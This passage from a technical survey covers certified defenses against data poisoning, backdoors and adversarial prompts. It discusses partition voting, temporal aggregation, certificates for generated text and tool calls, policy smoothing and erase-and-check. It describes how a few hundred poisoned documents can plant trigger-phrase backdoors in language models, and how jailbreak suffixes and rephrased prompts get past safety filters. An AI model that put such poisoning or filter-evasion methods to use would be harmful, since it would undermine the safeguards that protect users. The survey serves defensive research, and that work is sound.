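### Why data efficiency matters more than the voting rule

Where the conjecture holds, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Suppose that when each network is trained on 1,000 samples, the winner leads by 40% of the votes. A training set of 50,000 is enough for 50 networks, which gives a lead of 20 votes and a certificate of 10. If a better training method achieves the same percentage lead with 500 samples per network, there can be 100 networks, and the certificate doubles to 20. Improving the voting rule can help less, because neither Finite Aggregation nor a run-off can certify against an attack larger than k/2.

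The Maryland group tested this by training the networks in partition voting with stronger data augmentation, which shows a network altered copies of its training images. The new networks matched the accuracy of the old ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on traffic signs. After the group increased the number of partitions accordingly, the number of poisoned samples the vote could tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy. The group also changed the learning rate and batch size and trained for at least three times as many passes over the data, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement.

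One of the two augmentation recipes for CIFAR-10 came from an automated search on CIFAR-10 itself. If an attacker could have poisoned the images used in that search, the recipe would link all the partitions and invalidate the proof. The other recipe came from ImageNet and worked about as well, so the improvement doesn't depend on searching CIFAR-10.

The conjecture also implies that a defense much stronger than partition voting must learn more efficiently from data. A nearest-neighbor defense by Jia and colleagues seemed to be such a defense, because it tolerated far more poisoned samples when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compares images by the directions of their edges instead of learning features from scratch. When the Maryland group used a similar nearest-neighbor classifier inside partition voting, the certificates became about as large as those of Jia and colleagues' defense.

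Using features learned from another dataset can further reduce the data each classifier needs. In their bagging experiments, Jia and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet to extract features from CIFAR-10 images. This substantially raised certified accuracy with only 100 training images per classifier. The certificate then holds only if nobody poisoned the ImageNet network.

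## Applying poisoning certificates to large datasets and language models

On a training set of 1.28 million photographs, the largest partition vote that the Maryland group tested could certify an answer against at most eight changed images, and its accuracy was 18%. The method is better suited to fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A vote of 500 fine-tuned models has certified typical answers against almost 250 changed examples. No partition certificate yet covers the far larger datasets used for pretraining, where about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for a real attack.

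### Partition voting on 1.28 million images

Wang and Feizi tested partition voting in 2023 on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Since each network learns from less data, they also made the networks smaller, dividing the width of every layer by the square root of the number of partitions. A layer's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so 16 networks at a quarter of the width should together cost about as much as one full-size network. The results were:

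| Networks | Accuracy | Right class among 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s |
| 9 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s |

Training then took less computation than it did for a single network. Classification still took almost six times as long with 16 networks, partly because the computation in the last layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width.

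The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. Using three partitions lowers accuracy by almost 17 points, and the method can then certify an answer against only one changed image. With sixteen partitions, it can certify an answer against at most eight changed images, or 0.0006% of the training set. Accuracy falls much less when the right class only has to be among 100 guesses, so the method may suit tasks with a few broad categories.

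A developer can estimate the loss of accuracy before training the whole ensemble by training one network on a single partition. This estimate is pessimistic. With three partitions, one network reached 32.9% accuracy and the vote reached 35.9%. With 16, the figures were 10.9% and 18.3%. But training one network is much faster than training the ensemble. It took 1.2 hours instead of 3.7 with three partitions, and 0.2 hours instead of 2.9 with 16.

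Wang and Feizi also assigned images to partitions using a randomly weighted sum of pixel values, instead of the plain sum used in earlier work. The certificate already assumes the worst case, but an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't easily cause it by steering poisoned images into chosen partitions.

### Protection beyond the certified number

The same study measured how well the vote resists an actual backdoor attack. Wang and Feizi pasted a black square, the trigger, into the center of randomly chosen training images and relabeled them all as one target class. They then pasted the square into every test image and counted how often the classifier returned the target class:

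| Trigger | Poisoned images | 1 network | 4 networks | 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 66.9% | 2.1% |

A vote among 16 networks withstood thousands of poisoned images with the one-pixel trigger, although no certificate could cover more than eight poisoned images. The proof assumes that one poisoned image is enough to control a network, which is far from true for this attack. Against the large square, the vote had almost no effect once there were 384 poisoned images.

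Random partitioning leaves each network's data with about the same percentage of poison as the full dataset. The vote can therefore help against large attacks only if a network trained on less data is harder to poison at the same percentage. Wang and Feizi call this effect poisoning overfitting, because the network memorizes its few poisoned images without learning to respond to the trigger in new ones.

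In their figures, the one-pixel attack succeeds 75% of the time when 3,843 poisoned images are split among three networks, or about 1,281 each. That is close to the 67% for a single network trained on three times as many images, 1,281 of them poisoned. For this trigger, the number of poisoned images matters much more than their percentage. The percentage seems to matter more for the large square, since eight poisoned images per network, with 16 networks, work better than 32 in the full training set. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in width.

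### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens (words or parts of words), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

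Guarantees stated as percentages are hard to interpret when the number of poisoned examples an attack needs doesn't grow with the dataset. A guarantee against 0.1% poison covers 50 examples in a dataset of 50,000 and a million in a dataset of a billion. If an attacker needs about 250 in both cases, the first guarantee is too weak and the second is far stronger than necessary. It is more useful to compare the certified number of examples with the number a known attack needs. The figure of 250 is for making a model produce gibberish, which is a simple goal, and may not hold for other attacks.

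If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow, a defender with a lot of data benefits, because more data allows more partitions. But certifying a pretrained model against 250 documents takes at least 500 partitions. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion training tokens 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens per partition. At the same ratio of data to parameters, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which is too small to be a useful assistant.

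Such a vote would probably withstand far more than 250 poisoned documents in practice. If each small model also needed about 250 to learn the backdoor, an attacker would have to place about 62,500 to control half of them. Nobody has tested whether such small models need that many.

### Limiting the attacker's time

Someone who can post 250 documents online can often post 25,000. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore limit when an attacker can act and allow any number of insertions and deletions in that time. They define two measures:

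- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.
- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

Earliness and duration both include the first and last periods in full. If a company collects data until the end of December and an attacker is active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two.

The guarantee requires dates that the attacker cannot falsify. A company can record when users created their data, or when its own crawler first fetched a page. Recording only when the crawler first found a web address would be unsafe, because an attacker could later change the content at that address.

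Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains one new classifier per month on the latest n months of data and takes a vote among the latest k classifiers. An attack that began τ months before the end of the data can affect only the newest τ classifiers. An attack that lasted τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 consecutive classifiers, since each month's data is used to train n of them. To certify a prediction, the method counts all the affected votes for the rival class and checks whether the original winner still leads.

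Suppose n is 1 and six classifiers vote on a headline. The four oldest vote for "politics", the two newest vote for "world news", and "politics" wins ties. If the attack began at most three months ago, it can't change the three oldest votes, so "politics" wins with a 3–3 tie at worst, and the certified earliness is three months. The certified duration is only one month, because an attacker active for two months early on could turn two politics votes into world-news votes. An ordinary partition certificate for the same 4–2 vote would cover one poisoned sample.

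Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. For each of the last 35 months, the system predicted the categories of new headlines using only data from earlier months. With n = 1 and k = 24, a sizable share of the predictions had certificates against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54.1% of a single classifier trained on the latest month.

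News suits this defense because old data loses value quickly. Training on 12 months of data instead of one lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6%, though it raised accuracy on travel from 52.3% to 62.3%. Training on more months (a larger n) also weakens the duration certificate. With n = 12 and k = 24, even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to an attack lasting more than one month.

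The extra computation is small for a company that already retrains every month, because it can keep using its old classifiers. In the benchmark, all the classifiers share one pretrained language model and train only a final layer, so each headline needs just one run of the large model. The guarantee does not cover the shared model or an attacker who starts two years early and keeps going.

### When a certificate covers a backdoor

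A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input that the model later receives, but a partition certificate covers only changes to the training data. Wang and Feizi state that for the certificate to extend to backdoors, the trigger must not work on a classifier trained on clean data.

In the earlier example, 50 networks vote 33 to 14 for "cat" over "dog", and the certificate covers nine insertions. Suppose these networks trained on clean data and vote 27 to 20 when the trigger is in the image. The lead is now seven, so the certificate for that image covers only three insertions. If the trigger hid the cat's face and the clean networks voted for "dog", the certificate would protect the wrong answer.

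In a backdoor attack, a deployed system receives only the image with the trigger. Its certificate proves that a model trained on clean data would give the same answer for that image, but this may differ from the answer for the original image without the trigger. To guarantee the original answer, the proof has to bound the changes to the training data and the image together.

### Bounding training and test changes together

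*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) places four limits on the attacker: the number of training examples altered, the largest change to each one's features, the largest change to each label, and the largest change to the test input. The attacker may alter training examples but not insert or delete them.

The defense extends bagging by training each network on a random bag of examples with noise added to their pixels, and optionally to their labels. Each network then classifies a noisy copy of the test image. The certificate bounds how much the attack can change the joint distribution of noisy bags and noisy test images, using one or more f-divergences, which are measures of how far apart two distributions are. A small optimization problem then finds the worst vote shares consistent with these bounds, and the answer is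 certified if the winning class still leads.

Total variation distance, the measure from the Lethal Dose argument, is the simplest case. Suppose the attacker alters m of n training images by at most ε in l_2 distance and the test image by at most ε′. Each bag has k images, and the noise has standard deviation σ. A bag with s altered images contributes 2Φ(√(sε² + ε′²)/(2σ)) − 1. Averaging this over s, which follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n, gives a bound τ on how much any class's vote share can change. The prediction is therefore safe if the top class leads by more than 2τ.

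Take 60 altered images out of 60,000, bags of 100 and σ = 1:

| Attack | Lead that guarantees the answer |
|---|---|
| Any change to the 60 images, ordinary bagging | 19% |
| Changes of at most 1 to the 60 images | 7.4% |
| The same, plus a change of at most 1 to the test image | 79% |

The test image is much harder to protect because every network receives the trigger, while about 90% of the bags contain no altered training image. Using other f-divergences as well gives somewhat better certificates.

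Rose and Oprea tested the method on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with both training and test images altered by at most 1. Certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images altered. The earlier method of Weber and colleagues, which adds noise to the whole training set without bagging, certified nothing beyond 0.5%. Adding noise to the labels helped only on two-class tasks. The ensembles had 10,000 networks for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and needing so many networks rules out large models for now.

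The permitted changes are also small. Adding the 16 × 16 black square from the ImageNet test to a mid-gray color image would change the image by about 14 in l_2 norm.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines noise on the test input with ordinary partition voting. If an attack reaches r of N partitions and the noisy test images differ by a total variation distance of δ, vote shares change by at most r/N + (1 − r/N)δ. With five of 50 partitions changed and a trigger half as large as σ, a lead of 56% is enough to guarantee the prediction. Without the trigger, the required lead is 20%, or ten votes out of 50, as in ordinary partition voting. The developer trains each network only once, and the guarantee can cover inserted and deleted samples.

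### Stability and validity in generated text

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition voting to this process by having every model in the ensemble vote on the next token. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there.

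A poisoning certificate for a language model can guarantee stability, meaning that an attack cannot change any token, or validity, meaning that it cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase. In cleaning instructions, for example, changing the first word from "You" to "To" hardly matters, but telling the reader to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

Validity is often easier to certify because a harmful token usually starts with few votes. Suppose ten models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". The attacker's best strategy is to take votes from whichever rival is currently strongest:

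| Models changed | "water" | "cold" | "plain" | "ammonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Two changed examples cannot make "ammonia" win, and three can only if "ammonia" wins ties. But two are enough to make "cold" win by 5 to 4, so the stability certificate covers only one changed example. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the result of this strategy without listing every step.

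Their printed formula is wrong when the harmful token already has votes, because it returns the total number of votes the token needs to win without subtracting those it has. If "ammonia" has four votes and its only rival has five, changing one model's vote is enough, but the formula gives five.

For longer text, the algorithm certifies each position given the tokens before it and takes the smallest result. This is conservative for a harmful phrase, because the attacker has to produce every token in it. Voting on five-token phrases cuts the number of validity rounds to a fifth. With much longer phrases, the models rarely produce the same wording, so the votes are split among many phrases.

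### Choosing tools with 500 models

The largest test involved an agent that must call the right software tool for a request. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each partition. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights fixed.

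| | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 s |
| Vote, additions in all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 s |
| Vote, additions in the last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 s |

A radius of 249 means an attacker has to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is about the number of documents in the pretraining attack, and close to the limit of 250 for 500 models. The formula's error probably matters little at this radius. If the radius is the smallest over all other tools, most of which have no votes, then 249 requires at least 497 of the 500 models to agree. The error could matter more at the median radius of 163, where the votes are less one-sided.

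The test counts every tool except the one the model chose as harmful, so validity means much the same as stability for the choice of tool. A third of the calls went to the wrong tool, and these calls can also have large certificates. The accuracy lost to partitioning is unknown because there is no comparison with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples.

Training and deployment took less than two hours on one GPU, but each call takes 150 seconds, which is too long for most agents because they make many calls per task. Running all 500 models in parallel would cut this to 0.3 seconds at a much higher hardware cost.

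### Preference training with 20 models

Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned three small models on pairs of better and worse answers, a common way to make a model helpful and harmless. With 20 partitions, no certificate can cover more than about ten changes. The table gives the share of prompts for which the first token is certified:

| Model | Examples changed | Stability, plain vote | Stability, run-off | Validity, plain vote |
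|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

The run-off helps far more here than on CIFAR-10, probably because first-round votes can be spread over tens of thousands of possible tokens. The first token matters because many attacks work by replacing the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant answer. Guarantees for longer text are weak. With five changed examples, the stable part of an answer averaged one to two tokens with a plain vote and three to five with a run-off. Validity lasted longer, for 18 to 22 tokens.

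A collective certificate for validity, which requires the attacker to use the same attack on many prompts, reportedly protects the first token on 92.6% to 99.0% of prompts against nine changed examples. These figures are too high given the individual results. For Gemma2-2B, 34% of prompts have no individual certificate against seven changes. If the harmful token starts without votes, the winning token on such a prompt has at most 14 of the 20 votes, and an attacker who controls nine randomly chosen models succeeds at least 78% of the time. The attack would therefore succeed on about 27% of all prompts, so a valid guarantee could cover at most about 73%, but the reported figure is 95.5%. The discrepancy may arise because the printed optimization problem lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, the reverse of what the proof describes.

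Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack that altered about 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers. The attack trained the models to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" In the worst case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble's vote. The vote did better in all 24 comparisons. Part of the improvement may come from less training, since each model in the ensemble received 250 training steps and the single model received 5,000.

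All these guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-calling models start from the same pretrained weights, as do the 20 copies of each preference-trained model. A backdoor from pretraining would therefore be present in every model that votes, and even a unanimous vote would not protect against it.

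## Certifying agents, shifted data and prompt filters

Aounon Kumar was the lead author of three papers on attacks that do not target one fixed image. Policy smoothing guarantees a minimum average reward for an agent whose observations an attacker manipulates. Distribution-shift certificates guarantee a minimum average accuracy for a classifier when all of its test data changes. Erase-and-check guarantees that a filter still detects a harmful prompt after an attacker adds text to it, but the guarantee does not cover rephrased prompts.

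### Policy smoothing

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action using a rule called a policy, and receives a reward. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi consider an attacker who adds a perturbation to each observation. All the perturbations in an episode (one complete game or task), joined into one vector, may have an l_2 norm of at most B. The attacker sees everything that has happened so far and can save the larger perturbations for the moments that matter. In the video game Pong, for example, the best time to attack is when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

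The defense adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it. Each step still takes only one run of the network because there is no vote. To compute the certificate, the developer plays many noisy episodes without an attacker and records the rewards.

Earlier certificates for agents proved that each action stays the same under attack. If that proof fails at even one step, the certificate gives no useful bound on the total reward. Policy smoothing bounds the total reward directly, even when an attack changes the agent's actions.

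The usual smoothing proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centered on the clean input and the other on the attacked input. The proof fails for an episode's observations, even when they are treated as one long input, if the attacker can react to the agent's actions. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation. The attacker uses the remaining budget on the second step only if that noise has already pushed the agent toward a mistake. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise value, so the attacked observations don't follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount.

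The repair adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Among all events that have probability p under one distribution, the lemma identifies the one with the lowest probability under another. The adapted proof has four steps:

1. Remove the attacker's own randomness. If an attacker chooses perturbations at random, some fixed way of choosing them does at least as much damage.
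2. Let the attacker spend the whole budget, which cannot improve the agent's worst case.
3. Merge the last two perturbations. Once everything before them is fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian, and the worst-case damage depends only on the combined size of the perturbations. Perturbations of size 3 and 4 in consecutive steps are therefore equivalent to a single one of size 5.
4. Repeat the merging until the whole budget is in one number of the first observation. What remains is a comparison of two Gaussians a distance B apart, as in the usual proof.

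Suppose the agent achieves some goal with probability p when there is noise but no attacker. Under any attack within the budget, it achieves the goal with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins 95% of its noisy games is thus guaranteed to win, on average, at least 87% if B is half of σ, 74% if B equals σ, and 36% if B is twice σ. Improving this formula would require further assumptions about the game, because there is a one-step game in which an attacker can reduce the probability of winning to exactly the value the formula gives.

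For rewards with more than two possible values, the developer applies the formula to each threshold and adds up the results. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, so its average score is the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each step. In a three-step version with probabilities of 99%, 95% and 90%, the average score is 2.84. With B equal to half of σ, the probabilities fall to no less than 97%, 87% and 78%, so the average score is at least 2.62.

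### Results for agents and the attacks left out

Kumar, Levine and Feizi tested four tasks: Cartpole, a single round of Pong, the road-crossing game Freeway, and Mountain Car, in which the agent sets a car's acceleration on a continuous scale. They computed each certificate from 10,000 noisy episodes at 95% confidence. The software for Pong and Freeway randomly repeats some of the agent's actions. Without this, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations, so attacks on those observations would have no effect.

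On Cartpole and Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. An attack on the smoothed agents had little effect, which may mean that the certificate is too cautious or that the attack was weak. The attacker can plan only for the average effect of the noise, while the agent acts on a single noisy observation.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player scores 21 goals. The proof must also cover games in which one early mistake ruins every later reward, but in Pong one round has little effect on the next. An attacker who needs a budget of b to win one round needs about √21 × b, or 4.6b, to win 21 rounds. The noise would have to grow by the same factor to keep the guarantee, and the agent can't play with that much noise.

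Long episodes also make the certified change to each observation small. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) notes that an attacker who may change every observation by ε has a total budget of ε√H over H steps. A round of Pong takes about 100 steps, so a total budget of σ, spread evenly, allows a change of σ/10 per frame. If σ is 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can change one pixel in each 84 × 84 frame by about five levels out of 255.

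A sticker on the camera lens would change every frame by far more than the certificate covers. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who acts in the environment, such as an opponent who moves in ways that confuse the agent. It assumes the attacker can alter each frame only once, when it arrives, and cannot tamper with the agent's memory of earlier frames.

Later work has mostly improved the certificate under the same kind of threat model. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a larger certified radius. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the average reward with a measure that can give bad outcomes extra weight. In both papers, the attacker can still only add bounded perturbations to the agent's observations.

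### Guaranteed accuracy when the test data shifts

A classifier can also fail without an attacker, for example because a new camera records colors differently. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues published a certificate for average accuracy under such changes. It covers any new test distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε from the original. Here, that distance is the smallest average amount by which the images must change to turn the original distribution into the new one. Some images can change a lot if others change little, but every image must keep its correct label.

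The defense alters each image once at random and classifies the result. This takes a single run of the network, although the same image may get different answers on different tries. The proof has three steps:

1. Pair each original image with its shifted version so that the average distance within the pairs is at most ε.
2. Within a pair, the chance of a correct answer can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of altered images. For Gaussian noise and images a distance t apart, this is ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1.
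3. The curve ψ flattens as t grows, so the average of ψ over all the pairs is at most ψ of the average distance. The accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ε).

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, for example, the loss is at most 38 percentage points. If half of the images move by 2 and the rest don't move, the average distance is still 1. The second step then limits the loss to half of ψ(2), or 34 points, which is within the guarantee.

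Kumar and colleagues certify color shifts by measuring distance in the settings of the transformation instead of in pixel values. A color shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^a, 2^b and 2^c, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The size of the shift is √(a² + b² + c²), so doubling all the red values is a shift of size 1, however many pixels it changes. The proof carries over because two color shifts in a row are equivalent to one shift with their settings added. With σ = 10, a shift of size 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

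Noise with σ = 10 usually makes one color channel far brighter than the other two. A more extreme version keeps one randomly chosen channel, rescales it and sets the others to zero. The rescaling cancels any color shift. On CIFAR-10, this version had a certified accuracy of 87.1% under color shifts of any size. Rotating all the hues in an image by a random angle gave a certified accuracy of 87.9% under any hue rotation. The guarantees have no size limit because the classifier no longer uses the information that the shift changes.

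Computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds, with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, but the guarantee covers only the average over that distribution.

The theorem also covers adversarial attacks if the defender adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. The limit is then on the average l_2 size of the changes across images, so an attacker can skip images that the classifier already gets wrong and make larger changes to vulnerable ones. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was well above an undefended classifier's accuracy under such an attack.

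The method also applies to photos that their owners alter before publication so that a model trained on them performs badly on normal photos. If the alterations are small, a developer can train with noise, measure accuracy on altered photos kept out of training, and subtract ψ(ε) to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy on normal photos. However, the noise lowers overall accuracy substantially.

### Shifts that the distance excludes

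If no color shift can turn one image into another, the distance between them is infinite, so the color certificate guarantees nothing once images have even a little fog or blur. Kumar and colleagues list weather, user preferences and facial expressions as subjects for future work.

The distance is also infinite if the mix of labels changes, because an image may move only to another image with the same label. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a car that leaves a city and meets fewer pedestrians, even if its camera images are just as clear.

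*Available Guardrails* (2026) studies how such changes affect systems that answer only when they are confident enough, using requests to a digital assistant as one test. When 30% of the requests were outside the assistant's scope, the precision of a system calibrated on the old mix fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to exactly match the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting cannot help if the correct answers change but the requests look the same. At a severity of 2.5%, monitoring detected this kind of shift within 2,000 test queries only 11.3% of the time.

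### Erase-and-check

Chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests, but adding certain text to a request can make them comply. By 2023, attackers could generate such text automatically. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certified defense against these attacks. The attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, without changing or reordering P's own tokens. The added tokens may form a suffix, a single block inserted anywhere, or individual tokens scattered through the prompt.

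The defense, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which is a classifier that labels text as harmful or safe. Against suffixes, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter has flagged any of these texts.

Suppose the attacker appends six tokens to P and d is 10. Deleting the last six tokens leaves exactly P, so if the filter flags P, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were. The procedure therefore rejects at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as the filter flags without an attack. The same argument works for an inserted block if the procedure tries deleting every block of up to d tokens, and for scattered tokens if it tries deleting every set of up to d tokens.

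One flagged remainder is enough to label a prompt harmful because attackers have little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. A majority vote, as in randomized smoothing, would give a much weaker guarantee. With d = 20, it could certify at most 10 added tokens, or at most three if the filter flagged only four of the texts derived from the clean prompt.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The harmful prompts in the tests had 16 tokens on average, so with 20 added tokens the received prompt has n = 36:

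| Added tokens | Texts to check | n = 36, d = 6 | n = 36, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| One inserted block | nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 202 | 531 |
| Scattered | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 2.4 million | 55 billion |

### Detection, false alarms and running time

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge prompts, had a certified detection rate of 92% on 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, reached 100% on 120 prompts. These rates are the same for every type and length of attack that the procedure covers, because they depend only on how the filter handles the original prompts. The 120 prompts come from the same collection as DistilBERT's training prompts, and even for that collection, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

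A larger d costs time and can cause more false alarms. Against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The other results for DistilBERT were:

| Added tokens | d | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inserted block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| One inserted block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
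| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

The harmless prompts averaged only 14 tokens, which probably explains why raising d from 10 to 30 made so little difference for inserted blocks. Real prompts are often much longer. With d = 20, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 19,811 checks for one inserted block. Each check could raise a false alarm, and tests on short prompts can't show how many there would be.

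A faster version without a certificate checks a random 30% of the remainders. It detected more than 90% of prompts with 20-token suffixes in less than 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the original prompt only 30% of the time, so the filter must often flag remainders that still contain part of the suffix. The attacks in this test targeted the filter alone, and an attack designed against the whole procedure might succeed more often.

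### Rephrased prompts

The proof fails if the attacker rephrases the prompt, because it requires the original prompt to be among the remainders. If P consists of the tokens A B C D and the attacker replaces B with X, deletions can produce A C D but never A B C D. The filter may still flag the new prompt or one of its remainders, but the proof no longer guarantees it. A rephrased request is effectively a new harmful prompt, and the measured detection rate applies to it only if it resembles the test prompts, which were mostly short and openly harmful. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the harmful prompt itself to future work.

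Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check and five other defenses with 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The prompts had not been designed to defeat erase-and-check. The study focused on prompts that read like ordinary requests and have no separate block to delete, because the harmful meaning lies in the text as a whole. The success rate of these attacks did not change with the maximum number of deleted tokens, so the deletions added nothing to the filter.

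A certificate can cover replaced words if it relies on a vote over many altered copies of a text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens from each copy and returns the most common classification. Two texts that differ by a few inserted, deleted or replaced tokens still share most of their tokens, so random deletion often turns both into the same shorter text. Longer texts remain recognizable after more deletions, so *AdaptDel* sets the deletion rate according to length. The proof accounts for an attacker who changes that rate by changing the text's length.

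Huang and colleagues tested the method on four language tasks and report that its median certificate covers up to 10³⁰ times as many altered texts as the best earlier certificates. This is a smaller advance than it sounds, because allowing about five more replacements in a 200-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, multiplies the number of possible texts by 10³⁰. A full paraphrase can change nearly all 200 tokens.

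## Checking that a reported certificate is sound and useful

A certified accuracy depends on a proof, the program that implements it, and the test inputs. An error in any of these can make the number wrong, and even a correct number can mean less than a buyer assumes. Checking starts with the proof, because the other checks matter only if it holds.

### Validity of the proof as run

For randomized smoothing, the vote share in the formula must be a confidence bound computed from actual runs of the classifier on noisy copies of the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* avoids most of these runs. It estimates from a single run how noise would affect the class scores, fits a probability distribution to that estimate, and draws 100,000 samples from the fitted distribution. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling that distribution but not the error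 in the fit.

The paper's own results suggest that the fit has a large error. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, and the new method certified 85.4%. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 noisy copies measures a vote share to within about half a percentage point, so unless the two tests used very different networks, the correct class lacked a majority on most images, and certificates that assume a majority there are invalid.

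Even a valid bound has an error rate, usually 0.1% per certificate, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong. This hardly affects certified accuracy, but it matters for a claim that all 10,000 hold. That claim requires dividing the error rate by the number of certificates, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* does for its calibration images. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies that all agree, this correction lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.80. Rerunning the program on inputs that failed and keeping the best result raises the error rate to as much as 1% after ten tries.

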